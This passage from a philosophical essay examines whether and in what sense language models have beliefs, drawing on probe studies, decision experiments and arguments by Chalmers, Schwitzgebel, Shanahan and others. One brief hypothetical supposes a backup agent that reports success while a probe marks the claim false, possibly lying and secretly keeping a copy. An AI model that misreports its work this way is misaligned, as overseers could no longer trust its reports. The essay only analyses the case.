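| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless screening |

All three should lead to the same choice. The bet breaks even at a probability of 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. The other problems have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

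Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has kidney disease. For each decision j, the probability of a "yes" depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)) and βⱼ > 0

Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z makes "yes" more likely. A larger βⱼ makes the choice depend more sharply on z, and αⱼ and βⱼ together determine the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. With βⱼ = 2, the probability of "yes" is about 75% when z is 0.3 and 16% when z is 0.1. With βⱼ = 10, those probabilities are over 99% and under 1%.

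The formula's simplicity matters because a complicated enough formula could encode any behaviour in the digits of one number. The researchers also fix the scale of z by assuming that a model's stated probabilities equal z on average.

The paper estimated the formula's constants from some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each new case, it calculated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose choices followed z only loosely. Allowing two hidden numbers, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

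To test whether the predictions transfer, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all three framings:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 20% for the bet above. They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted choices in the third. They then did the same with the three kinds of case, and then changed both framing and kind of case at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, accuracy was well below its level without the change. Weaker models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

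For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other outputs combined. This weakens the worry that models have no reason to report their credences honestly without payment, at least for questions like these.

A simple computer program could pass much of this test, though. It could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and medical history and compare it with each threshold. Few people would say that the program had beliefs about the patient. It couldn't play Werewolf, however, so the transfer between kinds of case is some evidence of belief. The instructions also told models to reason in writing before every answer, so a model might work out the probability again each time and reach a similar figure because the patient's details are the same. A dispositionalist can count a reliable tendency to reach that figure as a belief, but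 a representationalist would want to know whether the model had any view about the patient before it began to reason.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models behave. The evidence supports this for single decisions about one uncertain fact, which are simpler than most of what agents do.

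### What models say about their choices

A model's behaviour can also conflict with its explanation for it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the best outcome for patients after five years. A formula that weighted each attribute based on a model's earlier choices matched its new choices 80.4% of the time. The attribute the model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time.

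Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When one attribute clearly mattered most, disagreement fell to 11.0%. Noise doesn't fully explain the remaining mismatches. In 314 cases where the formula and the model's report disagreed, removing the attribute the formula identified changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. Since the prompt states the aim, the weights plausibly reflect something like a belief about what helps patients, and the model's report is an imperfect guide to it. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of belief, limited to decisions of this kind.

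A model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons, such as by responding only to a sentence's wording. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, although it could be true. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences, including "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like people, the models mostly judged these sentences worse than ordinary ones but better than contradictions. When the speaker was reading the first part from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it. This suggests that they were responding to more than the wording.

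When Zheng and colleagues compared two of the models' judgements, the models did less well. In one case, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Many models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that someone had said this, they judged that a person in Robin's position was likely to have said it. A listener who interpreted the sentence by working out what speakers would say wouldn't make both judgements. The models' written reasoning often named Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it.

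The experiment concerns Robin's beliefs, not the models' own, but it is relevant because the first set of judgements alone would have suggested that models understand how assertion depends on belief. The researchers found the problem by testing more behaviour, without reading any activations.

### When a probe and behaviour disagree

Suppose an agent has to back up a customer's files and then delete the originals. It reports that the backup succeeded and deletes the originals, but a probe marks "The backup succeeded" as false.

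A representationalist would ask what effects the probed state has. If changing it to "true" changes nothing else, it is like Ledger's marks, and the agent's belief must be some other state, perhaps the one that led to the deletion. If changing it affects what the agent does next, such as whether it secretly keeps a second copy, the agent may well believe that the backup failed, in which case its report would be a lie.

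A dispositionalist would ask how the agent would act in other situations, such as when a colleague asks in private whether the files are safe. If it would act in every situation as though the backup had succeeded, then on this view it believes the backup succeeded, whatever the probe shows. If it would act as though the backup had failed in some situations but not in others, Schwitzgebel would call it an in-between case, and there doesn't have to be a further fact about what the agent believes.

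An interpretationist would compare two explanations of the report and the deletion: the agent believes that the backup succeeded, or it believes that the backup failed and wants to appear to have finished the job. These explanations predict different behaviour if, say, the agent can repair the backup without anyone noticing. The probe's reading is useful evidence about what the agent would do in situations nobody has tried, but it isn't part of what makes either explanation correct.

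The theories can often agree about actual cases in which a model's answers conflict with its internal representations. When Gemma 3 played opposite day, it gave wrong answers to factual questions while a probe still classified the right answers as factual. A dispositionalist can say that Gemma still believed the right answers and that the game masked its usual dispositions, as a role masks an actor's. An interpretationist can explain the wrong answers by attributing to Gemma a belief in the right ones and the aim of playing along. A representationalist can take the probe's reading as evidence of the same belief, provided that the state it detects functions as a belief.

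Slocum and colleagues' model used an inverse-cube law of gravity in physics problems but called the law false when checking a text. This inconsistency makes the model harder to describe. A representationalist might find two competing representations, each active in some tasks. Schwitzgebel could say that the model partly believes the false law. An interpretationist might find that no single set of beliefs predicts both kinds of answer, and attribute different beliefs to the model in different conversations.

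The theories differ most on a model like Patchwork, which consistently acts as if it believes a statement, although probes find no internal state that marks the statement as true. Interpretationists would say that it believes the statement, as would dispositionalists who don't require consciousness. Representationalists would say that it doesn't, unless a suitable state exists in a form the probes can't detect. A failed probe can't rule out such a state, because most probes read one place in the text and look for a single direction.

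## Deflationary uses of "belief" and their justification

People with different theories of belief will disagree about Patchwork however much they learn about how it works. A researcher who only wants to predict what a model will do next doesn't need them to agree. The researcher can use "belief" in a deflationary way, by stating a criterion for belief that doesn't require a mind and using the word only in that sense.

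The blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk at which such a definition might have helped. The speaker, who was studying medical decisions by language models, wanted to infer the models' values from their reported beliefs and their choices. Someone in the audience objected to the word "beliefs" because it isn't clear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what the speaker meant by the word.

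### Information that can serve any goal

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) applies to language models an argument that Dennett made about raccoons in 1995. A scientist could call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" instead of a belief, but would still reason about it as people reason about beliefs. For example, if the raccoon has registered that there is food in the bin, and it wants food, it will probably go to the bin. Dennett concluded that we might as well call the state a belief, in a sense he described as "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)".

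Hase and colleagues define a belief as an informational state that is separate from any motivational state. The information that a door is open, for instance, can be useful both to someone who wants to leave and to someone who wants to keep a dog indoors. They add that such states should combine with goals and with other information, and that a system with beliefs should respond to new information and be logically consistent to some extent. All these properties come in degrees. Criteria that are too strict would exclude much of what people sincerely say they believe.

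This use commits a researcher to saying that the model stores information flexibly, but not that it experiences anything. A model can still fail to meet this standard. Hase and colleagues tested whether models gave the same answer to "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates". They also checked whether changing that answer changed the answer to "A viper has a brain", as it should, without changing the answer to "A viper is venomous". Models with about 100 million parameters were consistent across rewordings less than 70% of the time, and changing one answer often changed unrelated ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. These models were much smaller than current ones, so the result can't be used to judge current models.

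### Whatever a stated measure returns

An operational use of "belief" defines it by the result of a particular measurement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use a probe developed by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, which gives each statement a probability for "true", "false" and "neither". They count the model as believing a statement if "true" has the highest probability, disbelieving it if "false" does, and suspending belief if "neither" does. The rule is exact but lenient, since a probability of 0.34 for "true" would be enough for belief if the other two were 0.33.

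They use this definition to measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other commitments. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. The stability of a belief P is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x stands for each of the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers run the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and apply a probe trained on such sentences. Suppose there are five other statements, and the probability of the belief about Oslo stays above t given four of them but falls below t given "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief's stability is then 4/5.

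Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. A statement's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, though the cause could be the statements themselves or the shared method of probing. The researchers also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is the most useful result because it shows that a definition based on a probe can help to predict behaviour, though the percentage doesn't measure how much more those beliefs shifted.

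Smolin and Wilder also use an operational definition, in which their hidden number replaces a probe's output. They set aside whether interpretationism is the right theory of belief.

A researcher who uses "belief" operationally is committed to the measurement that defines it and to whatever they have shown that measurement predicts. If another measurement gives a different result, neither has to be wrong, because each defines "belief" differently.

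### Generalized attitudes, quasi-belief and belief*

Chalmers's generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind, include states that represent the world without resembling sentences, such as a mouse's inner map of places. Chalmers notes that people who work on AI already have less loaded words for many of these states, such as "models", "probabilities" and "goals" instead of "beliefs", "credences" and "desires". Anyone who attributes a generalized attitude to a system must accept that the system represents things, but Chalmers leaves the exact conditions for each attitude to future research.

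Chalmers gives "quasi-belief" a more definite meaning. A system quasi-believes that p if it would count as believing that p under an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour. Interpretationists hold that this is what belief itself is, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new term. Saying that a model quasi-believes something therefore leaves open whether it really believes it. People have quasi-beliefs too, because their behaviour can be interpreted in the same way. Saying that models have "only" quasi-beliefs adds the claim that they lack real beliefs, which the definition doesn't support.

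The definition covers some very simple systems. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about those users.

Schwitzgebel's belief* is close to quasi-belief, but Schwitzgebel also lists what the behaviour should include. One example is a robot that assists a nurse. Someone moves a patient's pills while the robot is away, and at pill time it goes to the drawer where it left them. If it also tells people that the pills are there and, when it finds the drawer empty, asks whether somebody has moved them, then it believed* that they were in the drawer.

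Saying that a system believes* something means claiming that the system's behaviour follows a fairly stable pattern, while leaving open whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel asks only that the attribution be good enough for the task at hand, so how stable the pattern has to be depends on the purpose. He also expects people to drop the asterisk and the new sense to eventually become the literal meaning of "believe".

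### Belief as make-believe

Fictionalists keep the ordinary meaning of a word and say that people only pretend to apply it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) defends such a view of what chatbots write. On many theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless because no speaker intended anything by it. Yet people can learn facts from it, such as the capital of Burkina Faso. Mallory argues that they do so by playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who answers questions.

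Make-believe can convey real information. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a pocket calculator works similarly, because we "ask" it for a sum and treat the marks on its screen as an answer. Neither case requires anyone to be deluded. In the best-known story about the chatbot ELIZA, a secretary asked its inventor to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

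Mallory's account covers the text that chatbots produce and explicitly sets aside whether their networks contain representations, but it could be extended to claims about belief. "The model believes that the train leaves at nine" would then be literally false, but a listener would still learn from it how the model is going to act. Calling the sentence false is a stronger commitment than Chalmers makes, since someone who speaks of quasi-beliefs doesn't have to deny that the model has real ones.

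### Views with a similar name

"Deflationism" can also mean the view that language models have no minds, as it does in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). The paper examines two ways of debunking the idea that models have mental states and finds neither decisive. It defends a modest form of the opposite view, arguing that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models is some reason to think that models have them, as long as these states don't require anything as demanding as consciousness. Someone can use "belief" in a deflationary sense without taking either side.

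*The Deflation of Belief States* (Stainton, 1997) discusses the philosopher Arthur Collins's view that even human beliefs aren't inner states of any kind. Collins compares believing something to having won a game or being eligible to vote, neither of which is a state of a person's brain.

Collins argues that someone who says "I believe that it snows in Montevideo" is making a guarded claim about Montevideo, and is wrong if it doesn't snow there. The sentence "My brain is in state N", by contrast, could be true whatever the weather in Montevideo. Collins concludes that the first sentence can't report a brain state or, by the same reasoning, any other kind of inner state.

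Stainton objects that Collins moves too quickly from how people use "I believe" to what it means. Stainton adds that one might also complain that a fact about the word's meaning doesn't settle what belief is. A lottery winner holds a physical ticket, even though winning the lottery isn't a physical state. Similarly, a person's belief could depend on a brain state even if the two aren't identical.

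If Collins were right, no truth representation in a model or a person could be a belief in the ordinary sense. A researcher could still call such a representation a "belief" in a deflationary sense, because that use doesn't depend on what human beliefs are.

### The argument for a deflationary use

A researcher who has found a state in a model and calls it a belief can defend the word as follows:

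1. The researcher has stated a criterion for what counts as a belief.
2. The state meets the criterion.
3. Meeting the criterion supports every inference that the researcher draws from calling the state a belief.
4. The word "belief" does better than a neutral label would.
5. So the researcher is justified in calling the state a belief, in the stated sense.

None of the premises mentions minds, so someone who is sure that models don't have them can accept the conclusion. (A fictionalist needs a different defence, because fictionalism doesn't give the word a new criterion.)

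The first premise matters because the definitions disagree. Ledger has accurate truth marks but doesn't act on them, while Patchwork acts like a believer without having any such marks. Whether they believe that the train leaves at nine depends on the criterion:

| Criterion for belief | Ledger | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| Information that combines with goals | No | Yes, judging by its behaviour |
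| The verdict of a truth probe | Yes | Probably not |
| A hidden number inferred from decisions | No | Yes |
| Quasi-belief | No | Yes |
| Belief* | No | Yes |

If someone says that Ledger "believes" the train leaves at nine, a passenger who doesn't know that the speaker means a probe's output will expect Ledger to book a taxi in time for it.

The second premise is empirical and can be false, as it largely was for the small models that Hase and colleagues tested.

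Researchers can easily violate the third premise without noticing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example from a study by Luo and colleagues, in which a model had to keep a secret concept in mind during a guessing game. The researchers used an additional query to read out the secret and treated the result as the model's belief state. When the result drifted as the game went on, they took this to mean that the model's belief about the secret was changing.

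But the model may not have settled on any concept before the query. The query adds words to the model's input, which can affect which concept comes out. The readout therefore shows which concept the model favours at that moment, but doesn't establish that it had already chosen one. If the secret was an animal, the criterion would support "the model now favours the otter" but not "the model had been thinking of an otter all along".

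Luo and colleagues didn't claim that the model has beliefs in the human sense. That disclaimer doesn't answer this objection, because the doubtful inference was about when the model had made a choice, not about whether it has a mind. Researchers who use "belief" in a deflationary sense have to be cautious about each inference they make, as well as about consciousness.

### Why not use a neutral label

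The fourth premise needs the most defence. Researchers could avoid a lot of misunderstanding if they wrote "truth-probe score" or "state 4127" instead of "belief". Dennett replies that they would still reason about the state as a belief, but that supports keeping the word only if the reasoning is good.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that a more precise concept replacing an everyday one should be similar to it, exact, fruitful and simple. His example was "fish", which once included whales because they live in water. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that excludes whales. The new concept was similar enough to keep the name, and more fruitful because the animals it covers have much more in common than all the animals that live in water.

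**Similarity.** Like an ordinary belief, a deflationary belief can be true or false, combines with goals to produce actions, and changes in response to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's four proposed standards can be used to measure the resemblance in more detail. A deflationary belief may also involve no feeling of confidence and may disappear when a conversation ends. These are large differences, but Carnap allowed considerable ones, as in his whale example. Similarity doesn't require perfect consistency either. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also give conflicting answers when a question is worded differently.

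The everyday concept of belief isn't uniform, so it would be hard to demand that deflationary uses match it more closely. Schwitzgebel thinks that people sometimes treat beliefs as hidden causes of behaviour and sometimes as patterns in it, so a precise definition has to favour one or the other. Chalmers suspects that there are several related concepts, and that disputes about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal.

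The definitions vary greatly in how exact they are. Dies and colleagues' rule classifies every statement. Quasi-belief depends on what counts as an appropriate way of interpreting behaviour, and Schwitzgebel regards the vagueness of belief* as an advantage, since our concepts of human beliefs and personality traits are vague too. But an exact rule still depends on accurate measurement. If a probe tracks popularity instead of truth, the rule will count claims as beliefs because they are popular.

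Carnap calls a concept **fruitful** if it lets people state many general laws or theorems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves one such theorem: in almost all environments of a certain kind, a system's honest answers (those it considers most likely) are the same as the true answers if the system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the truth. Stating this theorem requires a term for what the system takes to be the case, as distinct from what it says and from what is true.

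Evaluators also need such a term. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so tests for deception depend on some account of belief, as Smolin and Wilder note.

Treating probe scores as beliefs can also help researchers find new quantities to measure, as it did in the experiment by Dies and colleagues. They took their measure of stability from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory of rational belief, which requires a belief to remain probable given anything else that the person doesn't reject. They could have written the same formula using only the words "probe score", but they would have had much less reason to think of it. The measure turned out to be related to how the models behaved under challenge.

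Carnap gave the simplicity test the least weight. Smolin and Wilder's definition does well on it, because one number per case predicted a capable model's decisions about as well as two.

Chalmers gives a further argument for keeping attitudes such as belief. In principle, a list of a model's calculations could explain everything it does, but people could hardly follow it, and it wouldn't show why the model acted as it did and might miss generalisations. Two models with different designs may perform entirely different calculations when asked about a train, yet both will tell the passenger to arrive before nine if they take nine to be the departure time and aim to help. Describing their beliefs and goals captures what they have in common. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better, and claims only that explanations by attitudes are useful for many purposes.

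### A coding agent that believes it is on Linux

Suppose a coding agent working on a Mac tries to install a program with apt-get, read processor details from /proc/cpuinfo and restart a service with systemctl. All three attempts fail because the two commands and the file are standard on many Linux machines but not on a Mac. An engineer says that the agent believes it is on Linux.

To give this a deflationary meaning, the engineer trains a probe on activations from many earlier sessions, recorded just before the agent wrote a command. The evidence available to the agent pointed to Linux in some sessions and to a Mac in others, and in the rest there was no evidence either way. The evidence took different forms, such as a file path, an error message or a remark by the user, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a single word. By the engineer's criterion, the agent believes that it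 is on Linux if the probe classifies its activations as "Linux" and shifting them towards "Mac" makes the agent switch to Mac commands. Marks like Ledger's would fail the second condition.

In this session the probe outputs "Linux", apparently because the user pasted an error log from a Linux server. When the engineer shifts the activations, the agent uses the Mac equivalents of all three commands, so the state meets the criterion.

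The engineer can now make predictions about commands that the agent hasn't written yet. The agent should look for the user's files under /home, as on Linux, and not under /Users, as on a Mac. It should also respond to evidence. If it runs uname, which prints the system's name, and gets "Darwin", the core of the Mac's operating system, it should change how it installs programs, reads the processor's details and restarts services. If it changes only one of these, the engineer was probably wrong to attribute a single belief to it.

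"State 4127 is high" would support none of these predictions until someone had worked out what the state does in each case. A label such as "the Linux feature" is better, but it gives only the topic. Suppose the user, still on the Mac, asks for a script to run on a Linux server. The topic is Linux again, and the script should contain apt-get, but the agent should still use Mac commands on its own machine. If the probe still outputs "Linux", it may be detecting which system the script is for. The word "belief" gives the engineer a reason to run this test, because it makes the claim about what the agent takes to be true of its own machine. It also suggests a remedy, telling the agent what machine it is on.

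The engineer isn't claiming that the agent has a mind or feels surprised when a command fails. The claim also doesn't imply that the agent's weights store anything about this machine, since the state arose from a pasted log and may not outlast the conversation. If the agent writes "This is a Mac" while the probe still outputs "Linux", the engineer can't yet call that a lie, because the sentence is true, the probe may be wrong, and the criterion doesn't test whether the agent was trying to mislead anyone.

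## Objections to the deflationary use

The engineer who says the coding agent believes it is on Linux relies on four premises: there is a stated criterion for belief, the agent's state meets it, meeting it supports every conclusion the engineer draws, and "belief" is a better term than a neutral label. Some critics think this use of the word claims too much, while others think it claims too little because models have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

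### Names that assume what they should show

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an early version of the first complaint in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers at the time often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott objected that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

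"Belief" can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on true and false sentences and calls its output the "belief score". The score falls while a user argues with the model, and the researcher reports that the model lost confidence. Only the name connects the score with confidence, and the score would fall in the same way if the classifier tracked the answer the model was about to give.

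This is an objection to the third premise, that the criterion supports the conclusions. The engineer can reply that McDermott was complaining about names given before there is evidence for them. In the Linux case, the engineer shifted the agent's activations and checked that its commands changed before using the name. McDermott's advice even implies that G0034 could be given a better name once the evidence supports one. But when a state is called a "belief" because it passed one test, people can still credit it with everything else that beliefs do, so the warning also applies after the test.

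### Shanahan's case for restraint

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, worries more about what such words lead people to expect. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. This does no harm, because nobody expects the watch to respond to correction. The shorthand is riskier with language models, some of which do better at reasoning tasks when a user tells them to think step by step. People may start to take it seriously and misjudge how far they can trust the system.

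In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could check a map, ask an expert or argue the point with her. The chatbot can do none of this. Alice may casually say that both of them knew the answer, but Shanahan doubts that "know" means the same thing in both cases. If Alice forgets the difference, the word "belief" is more misleading than a neutral label would be, contrary to the fourth premise.

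Some readers took this to mean that language models cannot have beliefs. Shanahan's later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), explains that the point was about how to use a word, not about what models ultimately are. On this account, "belief" ordinarily applies to someone who finds something out by looking, for instance whether a pot is full of water, and then adjusts what they do and say. A bare model, which only takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, is far from this ordinary case. A chatbot is a little closer, and systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot are closer still, so the word needs fewer caveats with each step.

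By this standard the coding agent needs fewer caveats than the chatbot. It can run `uname`, read "Darwin" and change its commands, which is much like looking into the pot. Shanahan's objection is therefore weaker against talk of agents' beliefs than it was against talk of chatbots' beliefs in 2022. It still has force in the Paris case, where the model hasn't acted or checked anything.

### Thermostats and robot vacuums

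A criterion for belief can also be so easy to meet that things nobody regards as believers meet it. Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum with a map of a flat counts as quasi-believing that the flat has a certain layout. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, regards such cases as a reason to avoid psychological words for AI systems altogether. In DeVita's view, explaining the vacuum's route by saying that it wants to clean the flat doesn't match reality. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue may only have been processing data where a person would have pondered moves.

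*AI Wellbeing* gives the usual reply, which comes from Dennett, that being interpretable as a believer counts only if the interpretation explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat switches the heating on because the temperature has fallen below its setting, and adding that it believes the room is cold doesn't help us predict anything more. The vacuum is a harder case. If someone moves the sofa, saying that the vacuum thinks the sofa is still by the window does help us predict that it will steer around an empty patch of floor, at least until its map updates. Attributing beliefs to the coding agent is much more useful, because nobody could predict its next command by working through billions of weights.

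The vacuum does meet the criterion for quasi-belief, so the ease of meeting that criterion does not threaten the second premise. It bears on the fourth premise instead. Talk of belief adds nothing for the thermostat, something for the vacuum and a great deal for the agent.

DeVita also objects that quasi-attitudes are "hollow". They describe a system as behaving as if it believed something, so a researcher who uses them could miss whatever is distinctive about its internal states. This is a fair objection to quasi-belief, which Chalmers defines by behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the engineer's criterion, which requires an internal state that affects the agent's commands.

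DeVita proposes a neutral vocabulary in place of the psychological one. In a K-state, a query draws on a body of information and yields an output. A B-state is the same except that the output comes with a degree of certainty from 0 to 1. In a D-state, the system ranks its possible outputs relative to a goal and returns the highest. These terms don't suggest feeling or consciousness, but systems qualify for them at least as easily as for quasi-beliefs. A timetable website that answers "nine o'clock, 90% certain" is in a B-state about the train. The definition also leaves out what the system does with its output, so the engineer couldn't infer from a B-state that the agent will look for files under /home.

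### From leaving the question open to answering it

A writer might carefully define "quasi-believes" to leave open whether a model has beliefs, then state twenty pages later that the model has only quasi-beliefs and so cannot have meant to mislead anyone. This conclusion depends on the model having no beliefs, which the definition left open.

The meaning can also drift the other way. If people drop the asterisk from "belief*", as Schwitzgebel expects, newspapers that report on the research will probably drop the definition too. The first premise requires a stated criterion, but readers who see only a quoted sentence won't see a criterion given in a footnote.

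Careless use is a reason for writers to check their sentences, though it doesn't make the definition a bad one. Since people have quasi-beliefs too, one check is to replace the model with a person. "Ahmed quasi-believes that the shop is open" is odd but true, and it allows that Ahmed may also believe it. Adding "only" before "quasi-believes" denies that he does, so anyone who writes that a model "only quasi-believes" something should give a reason for the denial.

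### Uneven behaviour

Language models have often been good at hard tasks and bad at easy ones. If success on one task is little guide to what a model will do on others, then calling a state a belief supports few predictions. In that case, either the state doesn't meet the criterion, contrary to the second premise, or meeting it doesn't support the conclusions, contrary to the third.

*Deflating Deflationism* examines a general argument of this kind, which it calls the robustness strategy. According to this argument, a model with some capacity should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough, so when it fails at some of them, we should be less confident that it has the capacity. The paper replies that a failure can have another cause. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no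 direct access to its letters, which explains the error better than an inability to count. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they lack beliefs about the story.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) similarly point out in *Going Whole Hog* that children give irrelevant answers and invent things, yet obviously have minds. They call it a fallacy to infer from a system's poor performance that it has no mental capacities.

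These are good replies to someone who denies that models have minds, but they help the engineer less. A deflationary attribution gets its justification from the predictions it supports, and if those predictions fail, the fact that people fail too does not defend it.

Chalmers gives a more useful reply. He argues that a core of consistency is enough to make a system interpretable, and that a system can have many quasi-beliefs while lacking them in domains where it is inconsistent. This seems right for a proposition like "Paris is in France", which a model will rely on in a quiz, an itinerary and a history essay. But researchers have to specify the core beforehand. Otherwise they can dismiss every failure as outside the core, and attributing the belief predicts nothing. They also have to specify which kinds of conversation the core covers, not just which subjects, because a request to play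 a villain can reverse much of what a model writes.

### Models that literally believe

Cappelen and Dever object to the deflationary use because they hold that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. They reject the suggestion that people who say ChatGPT understands a question are speaking loosely or pretending.

Cappelen and Dever start from what people can observe, and trust it unless there is evidence against it. For example, Anthropic's model Claude can work out how many results are possible when four people run a race that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them. There are 6 pairs who could tie and 6 orders in which the tied pair and the other two could finish, which makes 36 results. Answering such questions correctly is normally a sign of having reasoned, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that Claude reasoned. They answer the objection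 that Claude is "just" autocomplete by pointing out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

If they are right, the special sense of "belief" is unnecessary, but that doesn't make any of the four premises false. A state can meet the engineer's criterion and also be a belief in the ordinary sense, and the engineer can correct the agent's mistake without knowing whether the state is a belief in that sense.

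Another of their arguments does threaten a premise. They claim that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. Against necessity, they imagine a speaker who produces sentences by shortcuts, such as swapping words in remembered sentences, and who has corrected these shortcuts over time against the rules of grammar. This speaker follows the rules, even though a brain scan during speech would find only the shortcuts. Against sufficiency, they imagine that a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. This wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. They suspect a similar mistake in researchers who find the image that most strongly activates part of a network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network represents snouts.

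This is an objection to the third premise for anyone who takes a probe's result to show what a model believes in the ordinary sense. It is a weaker objection to the engineer, whose evidence includes an intervention. If altering the Argentina-shaped pattern reliably changed what the person said about Argentina, and changed nothing else, the shape would still be a coincidence, but the pattern would be a serious candidate for a representation of the country. Cappelen and Dever accept that such findings, together with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about what a model represents.

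*Deflating Deflationism* argues, more cautiously, that facts about how a model works or was trained debunk talk of its beliefs only if they offer a competing and better explanation of its behavior. The fact that a model multiplies matrices usually meets neither condition. It doesn't compete with an explanation by beliefs, just as an account of a person's neurons doesn't compete with an explanation by that person's beliefs. It also isn't a better explanation, because it is consistent with any output and so predicts none in particular.

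The paper then describes a minimal state it calls F-belief, after Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state with a proposition as its content and the usual causal role of a belief. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion. The paper addresses the objection that the account is trivial, since a model that meets the conditions for F-belief has F-beliefs by definition. It replies that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state rather than forming an arbitrary list, so a model that meets them has a state of that kind.

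That is a bolder claim than the engineer needs. The paper supports it partly by pointing to how people habitually attribute beliefs to models. It draws a comparison with the concept of a plant, where everyday usage helped show biologists which natural group to look for, even though kelp turned out not to belong. But everyday usage also once classed whales as fish, so it can't show by itself whether language models will turn out to belong, like oaks, or not, like kelp. If F-belief is a real kind, though, the third premise becomes easier to defend, because members of a real kind tend to share more than the features people use to identify them, as whales share lungs and milk with other mammals.

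### Taking the word out

McDermott's advice suggests a test for any conclusion drawn from attributing a belief in the deflationary sense. We can replace "believes" with a neutral label, such as "is in state S", keep the criterion for being in S, and check whether the conclusion still follows from the criterion and the evidence. If it doesn't, the conclusion depends on an assumption carried over from the ordinary meaning of "believes" that nobody has argued for.

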